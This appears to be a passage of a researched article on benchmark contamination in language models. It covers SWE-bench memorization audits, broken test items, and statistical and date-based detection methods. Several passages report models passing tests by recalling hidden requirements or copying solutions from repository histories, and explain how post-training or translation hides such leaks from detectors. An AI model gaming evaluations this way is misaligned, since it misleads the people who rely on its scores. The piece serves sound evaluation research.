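The task that made OpenAI suspicious supports the same conclusion. Its hidden tests require a setting named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django introduced the setting around version 4.1. OpenAI attributes this knowledge to Django's release notes, which are public and not part of the benchmark.

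Claude Opus 4.5's example is the weakest of the three. The model quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy package, and named the file and function they came from. The reference solution deletes those lines, but they are in the old version of the code, which every model gets at the start of the task. GPT-5's question had also already explained what the change was meant to do.

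Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave the strongest example. Given only the task's ID and a request for the text and solution, it reproduced the change to Django's rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. It also reproduced the description closely, but not word for word. It may have learned these from GitHub rather than from the benchmark file, because SWE-bench takes its ID numbers from GitHub, where the original discussion and the fix are on the same page.

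Under Angulo and colleagues' classification, a copy of the benchmark file is direct contamination, while Django's own code is derivative contamination because that code would be online even if the benchmark didn't exist. Filtering out the benchmark's files, with or without a canary string, would leave Django's source code in the training data. A developer could hardly remove that too, since people want models that know Django.

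Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to separate a model's knowledge of a project from its ability to fix it. They disguised the code by renaming its parts, changing their order and rewriting some of them, while keeping the bug and the program's behaviour the same. The scores of four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. Renaming caused the largest drop. The same disguise did not lower scores on tasks created after the models' release.

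This suggests that the models rely on familiar names to navigate well-known projects. It doesn't show that they memorized the benchmark, because long exposure to Django's public code would have the same effect.

### How much of SWE-bench Verified did the models memorize?

OpenAI's post contains one example per model but doesn't give the number of tasks rated "strong", and Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that the company did not publish its findings task by task. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it doesn't compare scores to support this or estimate how much exposure inflated them. Three examples can't establish its conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure and not ability, though the conclusion may be right.

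Chen and colleagues had experts reveal each task's description to four models piece by piece, from the general to the specific, and note whether the models produced anything they hadn't yet been shown. For each model, they found evidence of a leak on more than 65% of tasks. On more than 18%, the model recalled actual lines of the solution or details of the tests.

The 18% figure is more useful than the 65%, which also includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function. A programmer who knew Django well could often do that from the bug report. Chen's group did not run this experiment on tasks too new for the models to have seen, so even the 18% may include some good guesses.

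Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview roughly estimates how much memorization affects scores. A Claude model compared each solution with the reference solution and rated how likely it was to be memorized. Using a deliberately strict setting, Anthropic removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench. Without those tasks, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. This figure is only the change in the gap between two Claude models, either of which may have memorized some solutions, and it does not apply to ChatGPT.

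### Flawed tests are a different problem

OpenAI also abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of flawed tasks, a problem unrelated to training data. The company examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

- In 35.5%, the hidden tests insisted on details that the description didn't mention. One task from a code-checking tool could be passed only with a function named `get_annotation`, although other names would have worked just as well.
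- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single fault in a mathematics package, but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share is higher if any of the other 362 are also flawed.

A benchmark is defective if it grades correct work as wrong or wrong work as correct, which can happen even when the model has never seen the questions. Contamination depends on the model. The same benchmark can be contaminated for GPT-5.2 and clean for a model that finished training before the benchmark existed, and its questions may be flawless in both cases. The two problems also need different remedies, because better tests won't undo a leak and new questions can be as badly written as the old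 ones.

In SWE-bench Verified, prior exposure to the tasks helps a model most when the tests are flawed. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, most solutions written without knowing the name will fail, but a model that has memorised it can pass.

Anthropic reports a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so it failed about 30 of the 500 tasks. Even if all of those failures were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible, the model must have passed at least 51 of the 82. Either it had memorised some of the hidden requirements, or it was good at guessing them, or OpenAI was too pessimistic about those tasks. Anthropic considers its results consistent with some memorisation of the harder tasks.

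#### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Tests that used GPT-5 to question models about this benchmark had also found contamination, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete solution word for word.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and human engineers confirmed 249 (34.1%). The faults included overly strict tests, incomplete or misleading descriptions, and tests so lax that an unfinished solution could pass.

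These defects are not evidence of contamination. However, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests, lucky guesses or memory could explain some of those passes.

According to Ganhotra, OpenAI put an asterisk on GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score on the model's April 2026 launch page, with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorization. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories, which is acquired contamination rather than memorization.

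### When ChatGPT doesn't recite

A failure to recite is very weak evidence that a model is clean. Suppose, as before, that an exposed model would recite a question one time in ten, and that the tester starts with a 0.3 probability of exposure. If the model recites nothing, the probability falls only to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.28

Post-training makes recitation even less likely, because developers train chatbots not to reproduce copyrighted text. When Golchin and Surdeanu asked GPT-4 directly for examples from datasets, in all 14 cases it gave details about the datasets but not the examples. Their own method found exposure in half of the same datasets. Ravaut and colleagues describe research by Nasr and colleagues (2023) in which unusual prompts made ChatGPT recite long passages of training text that it wouldn't normally produce. So a refusal may be due to the wording of the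 request. Researchers can also look for traces of exposure without recitation by running statistical tests on a model's probabilities, but ChatGPT's chat window doesn't show those probabilities.

Better prompts can also make a model appear to have memorised a solution when it has not. GPT-5 could see the full solution and had 15 attempts to draw it out of the other model, so it could steer that model towards the answer without quoting it. OpenAI used a second judge to catch this, but that judge was also a language model. The method found memorisation less often on SWE-bench Pro, which is some reassurance, since prompts that gave answers away would presumably have done so there too. A stronger check would be to run the same procedure on tasks written after the models' training cutoff, where every "strong" rating would be a false alarm.

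A model may also remember a question without its answer. Golchin and Surdeanu included the label in their prompts when there was one, so a match shows that the model had seen the text but not that it had learned the label. The hidden-option test has the same limit, because the model was shown the correct answer and restored a wrong option. But ChatGPT recited CoNLL-03 with its labels, and a recited SWE-bench solution is itself the answer.

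A model that reproduces a memorised answer may not have needed it to solve the task. On one SWE-bench task, Anthropic watched Claude Mythos Preview work out a solution, build it and test it. The model wrote the same helper functions as the reference solution only at the end, apparently from memory.

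## Can statistical tests show that a model was trained on a test set?

Statistical tests can give strong evidence that a model trained on a test set, even if the model never recites a question from it. They check the probabilities the model assigns to a text for signs that the model was trained on it. Some work well on open models, but outsiders generally can't run them on ChatGPT because it doesn't reveal the probabilities needed.

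A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the model's probability for the whole text. The result is usually tiny, so researchers add up logarithms instead. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the probability of the text is 0.01 and its log-probability is

ln 0.5 + ln 0.1 + ln 0.2 = −0.69 − 2.30 − 1.61 = −4.60

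Training a model on a text raises the log-probability it assigns to that text. But a model also assigns high probabilities to predictable sentences it has never seen, so a tester needs a baseline. The tests differ mainly in which baseline they use.

### The order test

A published benchmark lists its questions in a particular order, and a model trained on the file may learn that order along with the questions. Baidu's ERNIE model apparently learned the order of the questions in HumanEval. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test based on this tendency.

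Suppose the makers shuffled the questions before publishing them. A model that never saw the file then has no reason to find the published order more likely than any other. The tester joins the questions into one long text in the published order, records its log-probability, and does the same for *m* random shuffles. Then

p = (number of shuffles that score at least as high as the published order + 1) / (*m* + 1)

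If none of 99 shuffles scores as high as the published order, p = (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01. With a clean model, the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 versions, so it would come first one time in 100. If four shuffles score as high, p = 0.05. The p-value is the chance that a clean model would give such a result, not the chance that the model is clean.

This version of the test is slow, because a p-value of one in a million would take about a million shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also developed a faster one. It splits the file into blocks of consecutive questions, shuffles the questions only within each block, and calculates for each block

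*s* = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders

A t-test then checks whether the average of *s* is further above zero than chance would explain. Suppose 50 blocks have an average *s* of 2 and a standard deviation of 5. The standard error is 5 / √50 ≈ 0.71, so the average is 2.8 standard errors above zero and p is about 0.003.

To measure the test's sensitivity, the group trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and inserted ten test sets, most of them with about 1,000 questions. The faster test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It caught all seven that appeared ten times or more, each with a p-value below one in ten billion. In further runs, the test began to detect sets at about four copies. This seriously limits its use on ChatGPT, since OpenAI's removal of duplicates could leave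 just one copy of a test set.

Oren and colleagues then tested four open models on eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Even if none of the models had trained on the test data, the 31 tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time, and the researchers treat the result as borderline.

The test can give false positives when a benchmark's questions are not in random order. On MMLU, it flagged 14 of the 57 subject files for models that could not have trained on them. The researchers dropped those files and found fairly low p-values on the rest for Llama 2 (0.014) and Mistral (0.011), but they call these results heuristic evidence, not proof. They recommend that benchmark makers shuffle their questions before publication and say that they have done so.

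The test also detects only copies of the file. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) points out that the test misses questions that reached the model reworded, in another format or one at a time. For example, questions that people typed into ChatGPT in separate chats would not preserve the file's order.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest method uses the average log-probability of the text's tokens, but this confuses familiar text with easy text. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the most surprising tokens. An unseen text usually contains a few words that the model did not expect, while training on the text makes those words less surprising. Their measure is

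Min-K% Prob = average log-probability of the *k*% least likely tokens in the text

They set *k* to 20. Suppose that in a ten-token stretch of the wedding question from the first section, the two tokens with the lowest probabilities are the parts of the invented name "Port Ellery". A model that hasn't seen the question might give them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, for a score of (−4.61 − 6.91) / 2 = −5.76. After training on the question, it might give them 0.2 and 0.1, for a score of −1.96. The tester then has to choose a threshold above which a text counts as seen.

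Researchers usually judge such a method by its AUC, short for "area under the curve", which doesn't depend on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three training texts score −2, −3 and −5, and three unseen texts score −4, −6 and −7. The training text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every training text scores higher than every unseen one.

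Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 on several open models. The training texts were Wikipedia articles about events before 2017, and the unseen texts were articles about events in 2023. They also applied the method to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, to look for copyrighted books in its training data. They could do this because outsiders could still get the model's log-probabilities for a text they chose.

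#### Why the early results did not hold up

The old and new Wikipedia articles differ in more than whether the model trained on them. The new ones mention recent dates, people and events, which could make them harder for the model to predict. Braun cites Das and colleagues, who found that a program with no access to the model could also tell the two groups apart.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) removed most of this difference in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They compared texts from the training and held-out portions of the Pile, the public corpus used to train the open Pythia models. Across five methods and seven types of text, the AUC stayed below 0.6 except on computer code. For the largest model, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.52 on the Pile as a whole. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also reports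 weak results for Min-K% Prob, with average AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62 on five open models, depending on text length.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why the methods fail. First, a large model trains on an enormous corpus and goes through most of it only about once, so each text leaves little trace. Second, held-out text overlaps with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a held-out Wikipedia text also occurred somewhere in the training data. The methods also fail on near-copies. When the group changed a few tokens in a training text, the methods often classified it as unseen with more confidence than they did text that really was unseen.

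Stronger methods typically require training many comparison models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) trained such models with up to a billion parameters. Nobody outside OpenAI could train comparison models for a model the size of ChatGPT's.

Pooling many texts is more practical. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference can work on large language models, but only when the tester combines many documents. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.55 means that training texts score on average about 0.18 standard deviations higher than unseen ones. That gap is too small to judge a single question. But with 1,000 benchmark questions and 1,000 unseen ones, the standard error of the difference in averages is only about 0.045 standard deviations,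 so the gap would be about four standard errors. For this comparison to be valid, the unseen questions must resemble the benchmark in every other way.

#### The missing false-positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no such comparison can prove a claim about a commercial model. To be convincing, a tester must show that the method rarely accuses a clean model. That means knowing how the same model would score the text if it had not been in the training data, which would require retraining the model without it. Outsiders can't do that, so they look for substitutes:

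- They can use texts written after the training cutoff, but newer texts differ from older ones, as in the Wikipedia comparison.
- They can use texts from just before and just after the cutoff. This helps only with texts from around that date, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material.
- They can compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but publication changes the rest of the web.

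The third problem is that online discussion of a benchmark question could lead a model to assign it a higher probability, even if the model wasn't trained on the benchmark itself. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on the web, but not on her books, would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne" because of all the reviews and fan pages.

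A valid test is possible if the makers of a benchmark prepare for it before publication. They could draw a random code from *N* possible codes and hide it in the file. Later, a tester ranks all *N* codes by the probability the model gives them. If the model never trained on the hidden code, then

chance that the code ranks in the top *k* ≤ *k* / *N*

With 10,000 possible codes, the code would rank in the top 100 by chance at most 1% of the time. The test fails if the code also appears on other web pages, as BIG-bench's canary string does.

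Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. One is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice, and the other is long verbatim recitation, discussed in the previous section. The order test also avoids their main objection if the benchmark's makers shuffled the questions, because the published order, like the code, was then chosen at random from all the possibilities.

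### Context tests

Context tests compare a model with itself. The tester measures how well the model predicts a benchmark question, then measures again with another question from the same benchmark placed before it. If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra question usually improves the prediction by revealing the format, style and subject. If the model trained on the benchmark, it has already learned these, so the extra question helps less and may even interfere with its recall of the text.

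Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, call their version CoDeC. For each question they calculate

Δ = average log-probability per token with the extra question − the same without it

The contamination score is the percentage of questions with a negative Δ. If five questions have Δ values of +0.3, +0.2, −0.1, +0.4 and +0.1, the extra question hurt in one case out of five, so the score is 20%.

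On open models with known training data, CoDeC nearly always gave scores above 80% to datasets the model had trained on and below 60% to unseen datasets. Its AUC was 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob, which means that a training dataset almost always got a higher CoDeC score than an unseen one. These figures are for whole datasets, so they don't show that CoDeC can pick out individual leaked questions.

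The unseen datasets were newer than the training data, so they could have differed in other ways too. But the group also trained four models on datasets it chose, including previously unseen ones, and the scores rose above 90% each time. That result can't be due to the age of the texts.

A high CoDeC score still doesn't prove that the test questions leaked. When Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score was also very high on MMLU questions left out of its training. CoDeC therefore can't distinguish training on the test set from training on similar questions. It might flag GPT-4 on GSM8K, for example, because OpenAI trained the model on part of the benchmark's training set.

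CoDeC also failed on GPT-OSS 20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. It gave the model a score above 99% on every dataset, and the model's confidence fell even when the extra text was identical to the text it had to predict. Zawalski and colleagues concluded that heavy training for chat and reasoning had made the model poor at continuing ordinary text, because it tended to end the passage and start a conversation. ChatGPT's models have also been trained heavily for chat and reasoning, so CoDeC might give false alarms on them too.

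### A context test without log-probabilities

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, proposed a context test that needs only the model's replies. The tester gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether it produces the correct next token, first without and then with related texts from the same dataset. Most answers stay the same. The score uses only the ones that change:

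score = changes from right to wrong / all changes

In one example, a small open model read a patent from its training data. The related texts corrected 2 of its predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. With a patent from 2025, the related texts corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 1/11, or 0.09.

Only about a tenth of positions change, so checking every token would waste most of the effort. The method instead checks at most 16 positions per text, all where the preceding words also appear in the related texts. With 100 texts per dataset and two requests per position, a test takes at most 3,200 requests.

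#### Results on models with known training data

On 11 open models, the method had a dataset-level AUC of 0.952, close to the 0.961 that Lau and colleagues measured for CoDeC, which needs log-probabilities. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it identified 116 of 129 training datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. For single documents, the AUC was only 0.780.

The unseen datasets were again newer than the training data, and a program could partly tell the two groups apart from their text alone, with an AUC of 0.718. To check whether this difference explained their results, Lau and colleagues trained 14 models on randomly chosen datasets, producing 56 versions. Their own test's AUC fell to 0.858 but remained far above chance.

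They also trained a small model on either GSM8K or a programming benchmark called MBPP. After training on GSM8K, the model scored 0.53 on GSM8K and 0.07 on MBPP. After training on MBPP, it scored 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.64 on MBPP. The score was much higher on whichever benchmark the model had trained on, although the two benchmarks look very different as text.

#### Results on commercial models

Lau and colleagues then tested five recent models through commercial services for at most $133 in total. They did not test any OpenAI model. As controls, they used Reddit posts from 2026 and problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, which the models had probably not seen. The table also includes Wikipedia text, which the models had almost certainly seen.

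| Model | MMLU | AIME 2026 (control) | Reddit 2026 (control) | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-k2.6 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.00 | no changes | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.00 | no changes | 0.00 | 0.86 |

MMLU scored at or below the controls on all five models. This does not show that the models weren't trained on it, because on Kimi and DeepSeek even Wikipedia did not stand out clearly from the controls. Lau and colleagues suggest that the method struggles with these models because they already predict most tokens in familiar formats correctly, so few answers change and the score depends on a handful of positions. The controls may also be imperfect, since the training cutoffs of Kimi-k2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are not public.

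The Claude results are unusable. In about 93% of the replies without related texts, Claude responded as an assistant to a user instead of continuing the text. The correct next token appeared at only about 1% of positions. Opus scored a perfect 1.00 on one mathematics benchmark, but that score came from three changed answers in a single document.

### Can an outsider run these tests on ChatGPT?

The order test, Min-K% Prob and CoDeC all require the log-probability of a text that the tester supplies. ChatGPT's chat window doesn't show log-probabilities, so a tester would have to get them from OpenAI's API. Lau and colleagues report that the APIs for frontier models provide little or no log-probability information and that major providers increasingly restrict it. If this holds for the models now in ChatGPT, outsiders can't run any of the three tests on them. Some OpenAI models may be exceptions,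 so a tester would have to check the specific model.

Partial access may not be enough either. An API that gives log-probabilities only for the model's own replies does not reveal the probability the model assigns to a test question. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K% Prob, also needs the probability of every token in the model's vocabulary. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) describes these probabilities as unavailable for closed models such as GPT-3.

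The test by Lau and colleagues doesn't use log-probabilities, but it depends on assistant prefill, a feature that lets the tester write the start of the model's reply and have the model continue it. Without prefill, a chatbot that receives "Nineteen wedding guests in Port" will probably ask what the user wants instead of supplying the next word. In a check on open models, the correct next token came first 72.6% of the time with prefill and 1.6% of the time when the text was sent as a user's message.

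ChatGPT's chat window has no prefill, so the method doesn't work there. Some providers have also withdrawn prefill from the APIs for their newer models. OpenAI can use it internally, as it did in its SWE-bench audit. It also has its models' weights, so it could run all of these tests and publish the results.

### How post-training and translation hide exposure

Even with full access, a tester might find nothing because later training can hide the evidence. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions. Several simple methods, including Min-K% Prob, could distinguish the leaked questions from the other half with an AUC of about 0.73. A stronger method that used a comparison model reached 0.89.

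The group then gave the model further reinforcement learning on unrelated questions, and the AUCs kept falling as this training went on. The model had become more confident in its answers to both leaked and unseen questions, which narrowed the gap that the methods rely on. But it still benefited from the leak, averaging 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same kind of training without the leaked questions.

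In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues took models that were already good at reasoning and trained them on the leaked questions and solutions as the final step. Almost every detection method did about as well as guessing. The models had also become more confident on similar unseen questions, so the leaked ones no longer stood out.

Not all post-training has this effect. Lau and colleagues found that their test worked about as well on most models after those models had been trained on demonstrations and human preferences. But they were looking for whole datasets from pretraining, whereas Wang's group looked for individual questions leaked during post-training. ChatGPT's models go through extensive reinforcement learning, so a negative result from a method like Min-K% Prob would be weak evidence that they hadn't seen the test questions.

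Translation can also hide a leak. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small open models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions and then tested them in English. All four improved, and Mistral-7B rose from 57.7% to 69.0%. But Min-K%++ did not detect the leak when applied to the English questions, with AUCs between 0.33 and 0.44. The hidden-option test from the previous section gave a clear signal for only some of the models.

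Abbas and colleagues suggest asking each question in English, Arabic and French and counting how often the model gives the same answer in all three. For one Llama model, that share rose from 18% to 53% after the model trained on half of the translated questions. This method needs only the model's answers, so anyone could try it on ChatGPT. But a model that knows the subject will also give the same answer in all three languages.

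## Do lower scores on new or rewritten questions show contamination?

A lower score on new questions can be a sign of contamination, but only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. As with the LSAT questions that OpenAI flagged, the gap could reflect inflated scores on the old questions, a difference in difficulty, or both. Anyone can make this comparison with ChatGPT, because it requires only the model's answers.

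Difficulty here means anything that would make the new questions harder for a model that had seen neither set, such as tougher problems or events that few people have written about. To keep such differences small, researchers have compared questions from just before and just after a model's training cutoff, or written new questions to match an existing benchmark.

### GPT-4 and the Codeforces problems

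In March 2023, software engineer Horace He tested GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. AI Snake Oil reported that GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling on the old problems would be 1 in 184,756. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the newer "easy" problems might have been harder.

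Narayanan and Kapoor then tested GPT-4 on problems from 2021, the year of its training cutoff. It regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Contest organizers are unlikely to have made their easy problems much harder within a week, so this is better evidence of exposure than He's comparison, although Narayanan and Kapoor gave no counts. When they entered a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest it came from, without web access.

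None of this affects the Codeforces rating in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. OpenAI used recent problems, found no overlap with the training data, and reported a very low rating.

### Popular problems before and after the cutoff

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before September 2021 and 1,378 from after it. They also tested the models on 765 older and 72 newer problems from Project Euler, a site with math puzzles that usually have a single number as the answer.

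Either exposure or difficulty could explain a gap between old and new scores, so the group also counted how often each problem's name or ID number appeared in public code on GitHub. Problems with many mentions probably had more copies in the training data. If those copies helped GPT-4, it should have done better on popular problems than on less popular ones before the cutoff, but not after it. If popular problems were simply easier, GPT-4 should have done better on them in both periods.

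The group used a regression that controlled for each problem's official difficulty rating. The results are odds ratios, which give the factor by which the odds of success change for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of mentions. A ratio of 1 means no relationship.

| Site and model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, GPT-4 | 1.045 | 1.000 |
| Codeforces, GPT-3.5 | 1.025 | 1.014 |
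| Project Euler, GPT-4 | 1.478 | no problems solved |
| Project Euler, GPT-3.5 | 1.277 | no problems solved |

For GPT-4 on Codeforces, the relationship disappears after the cutoff, as expected if contamination had occurred. The relationship is also very weak, since an odds ratio of 1.045 would raise a 50% chance of success only to 51.1%. For GPT-3.5, the two Codeforces ratios are too close to tell apart. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, a 2024 presentation of the study, required a statistically significant difference between the two periods to conclude that contamination had occurred, and reported likely contamination for GPT-4 on both sites.

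On Project Euler, the models had to answer without running code, so the group was fairly sure that the correct answers came from memory. That is plausible for the hard puzzles, but a model could work out some of the easy ones.

Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have changed over time. The Codeforces problems did change, with the median input in the published test cases growing from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. The models were also no better at recalling the titles of problems with many mentions, even though the group had counted mentions by searching for those titles. This result fits poorly with the theory that repeated copies strengthened the models' memory.

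### Tasks the models had never seen

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, looked at whole datasets instead of single problems. They asked whether a model had trained on any examples of a task, because such training means a test is no longer zero-shot, even if its questions are new.

They tested 12 models, five of them from OpenAI, on 16 classification datasets. Of the 192 combinations, 136 paired a model with a dataset released before the model's training data was collected, and 56 with a dataset released afterwards. For each combination, they checked whether the model beat the "majority baseline", the score from always giving the most common label. Models beat it significantly more often on the older datasets.

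Newer datasets might be harder. To check this, Li and Flanigan looked at how earlier language models scored after training on each task, and found no relationship between those scores and the year the dataset was released. This is a useful control, but a task that is easy to learn from thousands of examples may still be hard to do from instructions alone.

They found that models almost never succeeded without possible exposure. They removed five of the 56 newer combinations because the model could produce examples of the task when asked. The model clearly beat the majority baseline in only one of the remaining 51.

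We can learn little about ChatGPT from that figure. Li and Flanigan counted any plausible example a model produced as a sign of exposure, even if it didn't match one in the dataset. A capable model could invent such an example from the name of the task, so their rule tended to remove the strongest models. For GPT-3.5, it removed two of the four newer datasets. Most of the remaining model-dataset combinations involved weaker models, and the open models among them scored close to the majority baseline even on datasets from before 2021.

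One dataset that Li and Flanigan removed shows that a release date can be misleading. It contains statements from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee and was released in 2023, after the cutoff of every OpenAI model in the study, but GPT-3.5 still did well on it. The dataset's creators had already tested OpenAI's models on it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have trained on those queries.

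### A small drop on a new exam

On another test, GPT-4's score hardly changed. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (Arora, Singh and Mausam, 2023) introduced JEEBench, a set of 515 physics, chemistry and math questions from the 2016 to 2023 entrance exams for India's leading engineering institutes. Students took the 2023 exam on 4 June, long after GPT-4's training cutoff.

GPT-4 scored 0.338 out of 1 on the 65 questions from 2023 and 0.396 on the other 450. Arora and colleagues concluded that there was little contamination and that the benchmark accurately reflected GPT-4's reasoning. They noted that some of the older exams, such as the one from 2017, were easier, which would explain part of the gap.

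However, with only 65 new questions, the 5.8-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. The result is consistent with exposure adding nothing to the model's older scores, or adding more than 15 points.

The group also searched public web collections for the questions and gave GPT-4 the beginning of each question to complete. These checks suggested that about 6% of the questions had leaked. By the formula in the first section, that much leakage could have added at most 3.9 points to the score on the older questions, even if GPT-4 had answered every leaked question from memory. If the checks found most of the leaks, this result is more reassuring than the comparison of exam years.

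The JEEBench and Codeforces findings about GPT-4 could both be correct. Codeforces publishes contestants' full solutions, and programmers copy them to many other sites. Memorizing a program may also help a model more than memorizing an exam question without its worked solution.

### How rewording can remove the drop

Whether scores fall after the cutoff can depend on who wrote the questions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with known cutoffs on 1,643 multi-step problems, which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote from math and physics papers posted online over 26 months. The average score was 2.2 points higher on problems from papers posted after the cutoff, though it should have been lower if the models had benefited from training on the older papers.

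The group then used papers from the same collection to make fill-in-the-blank questions. It removed five important terms from each abstract and asked the models to restore them. This time, scores tended to fall after the cutoff. The group also made multiple-choice questions from dated news items on Wikipedia and tested them before and after o4-mini had reworded them. These are the results for OpenAI's models:

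| Questions | Model | Change after the cutoff (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems written from physics papers | o3-mini | +4.9 |
| | o4-mini | +3.7 |
| Blanks in abstracts | o4-mini | −0.7 |
| Blanks in abstracts from an earlier study | GPT-4o-mini | −3.8 |
| News, original wording | GPT-3.5 | −2.7 |
| | GPT-4 | −1.0 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | −7.6 |
| News, reworded | GPT-3.5 | −0.6 |
| | GPT-4 | +2.8 |
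| | GPT-4o-mini | −5.0 |

Several of these changes are small. The 0.7-point drop for o4-mini on the abstracts could easily be chance, because the result comes from about 2,000 blanks and has a margin of error of at least four points either way. Most of GPT-4o-mini's drop on the news questions also remained after rewording.

Scores on news questions can drop even if the test never leaked, because the model's knowledge is out of date. A model can't know about an event that happened after its training data ends. It will also have read less about events shortly before the cutoff than about older ones, because people go on writing about an event for years.

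The most important case for ChatGPT is LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems labeled by release date. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on problems released after their training cutoffs. When o4-mini reworded 400 of the problems without changing the solutions, there was no longer a clear drop. The rewording may have kept the models from recognizing problems they had memorized, or o4-mini may have written clearer descriptions, which would help most with unfamiliar problems.

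To test how much wording affects recall, the group used OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. They chose 40 papers that were certainly in that data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer to a question about each paper. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for problems that o4-mini had written from the same papers. The model had trained on the papers in both cases, but relied on them much less when answering the rewritten problems.

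A flat score across the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, as *Test of Time* stresses. It is better evidence that memorization doesn't help with those particular questions. The rise after the cutoff remains unexplained, though *Test of Time* suggests that newer papers may have led to easier problems.

#### A flat curve for GPT-5.2

*InteractBench* (2026) looked for a sudden drop in the scores of six newer models, including GPT-5.2, on dated competitive programming tasks and found only gradual changes. But each point on its curves is the average score on all problems from a given year onwards, which can hide a sudden drop.

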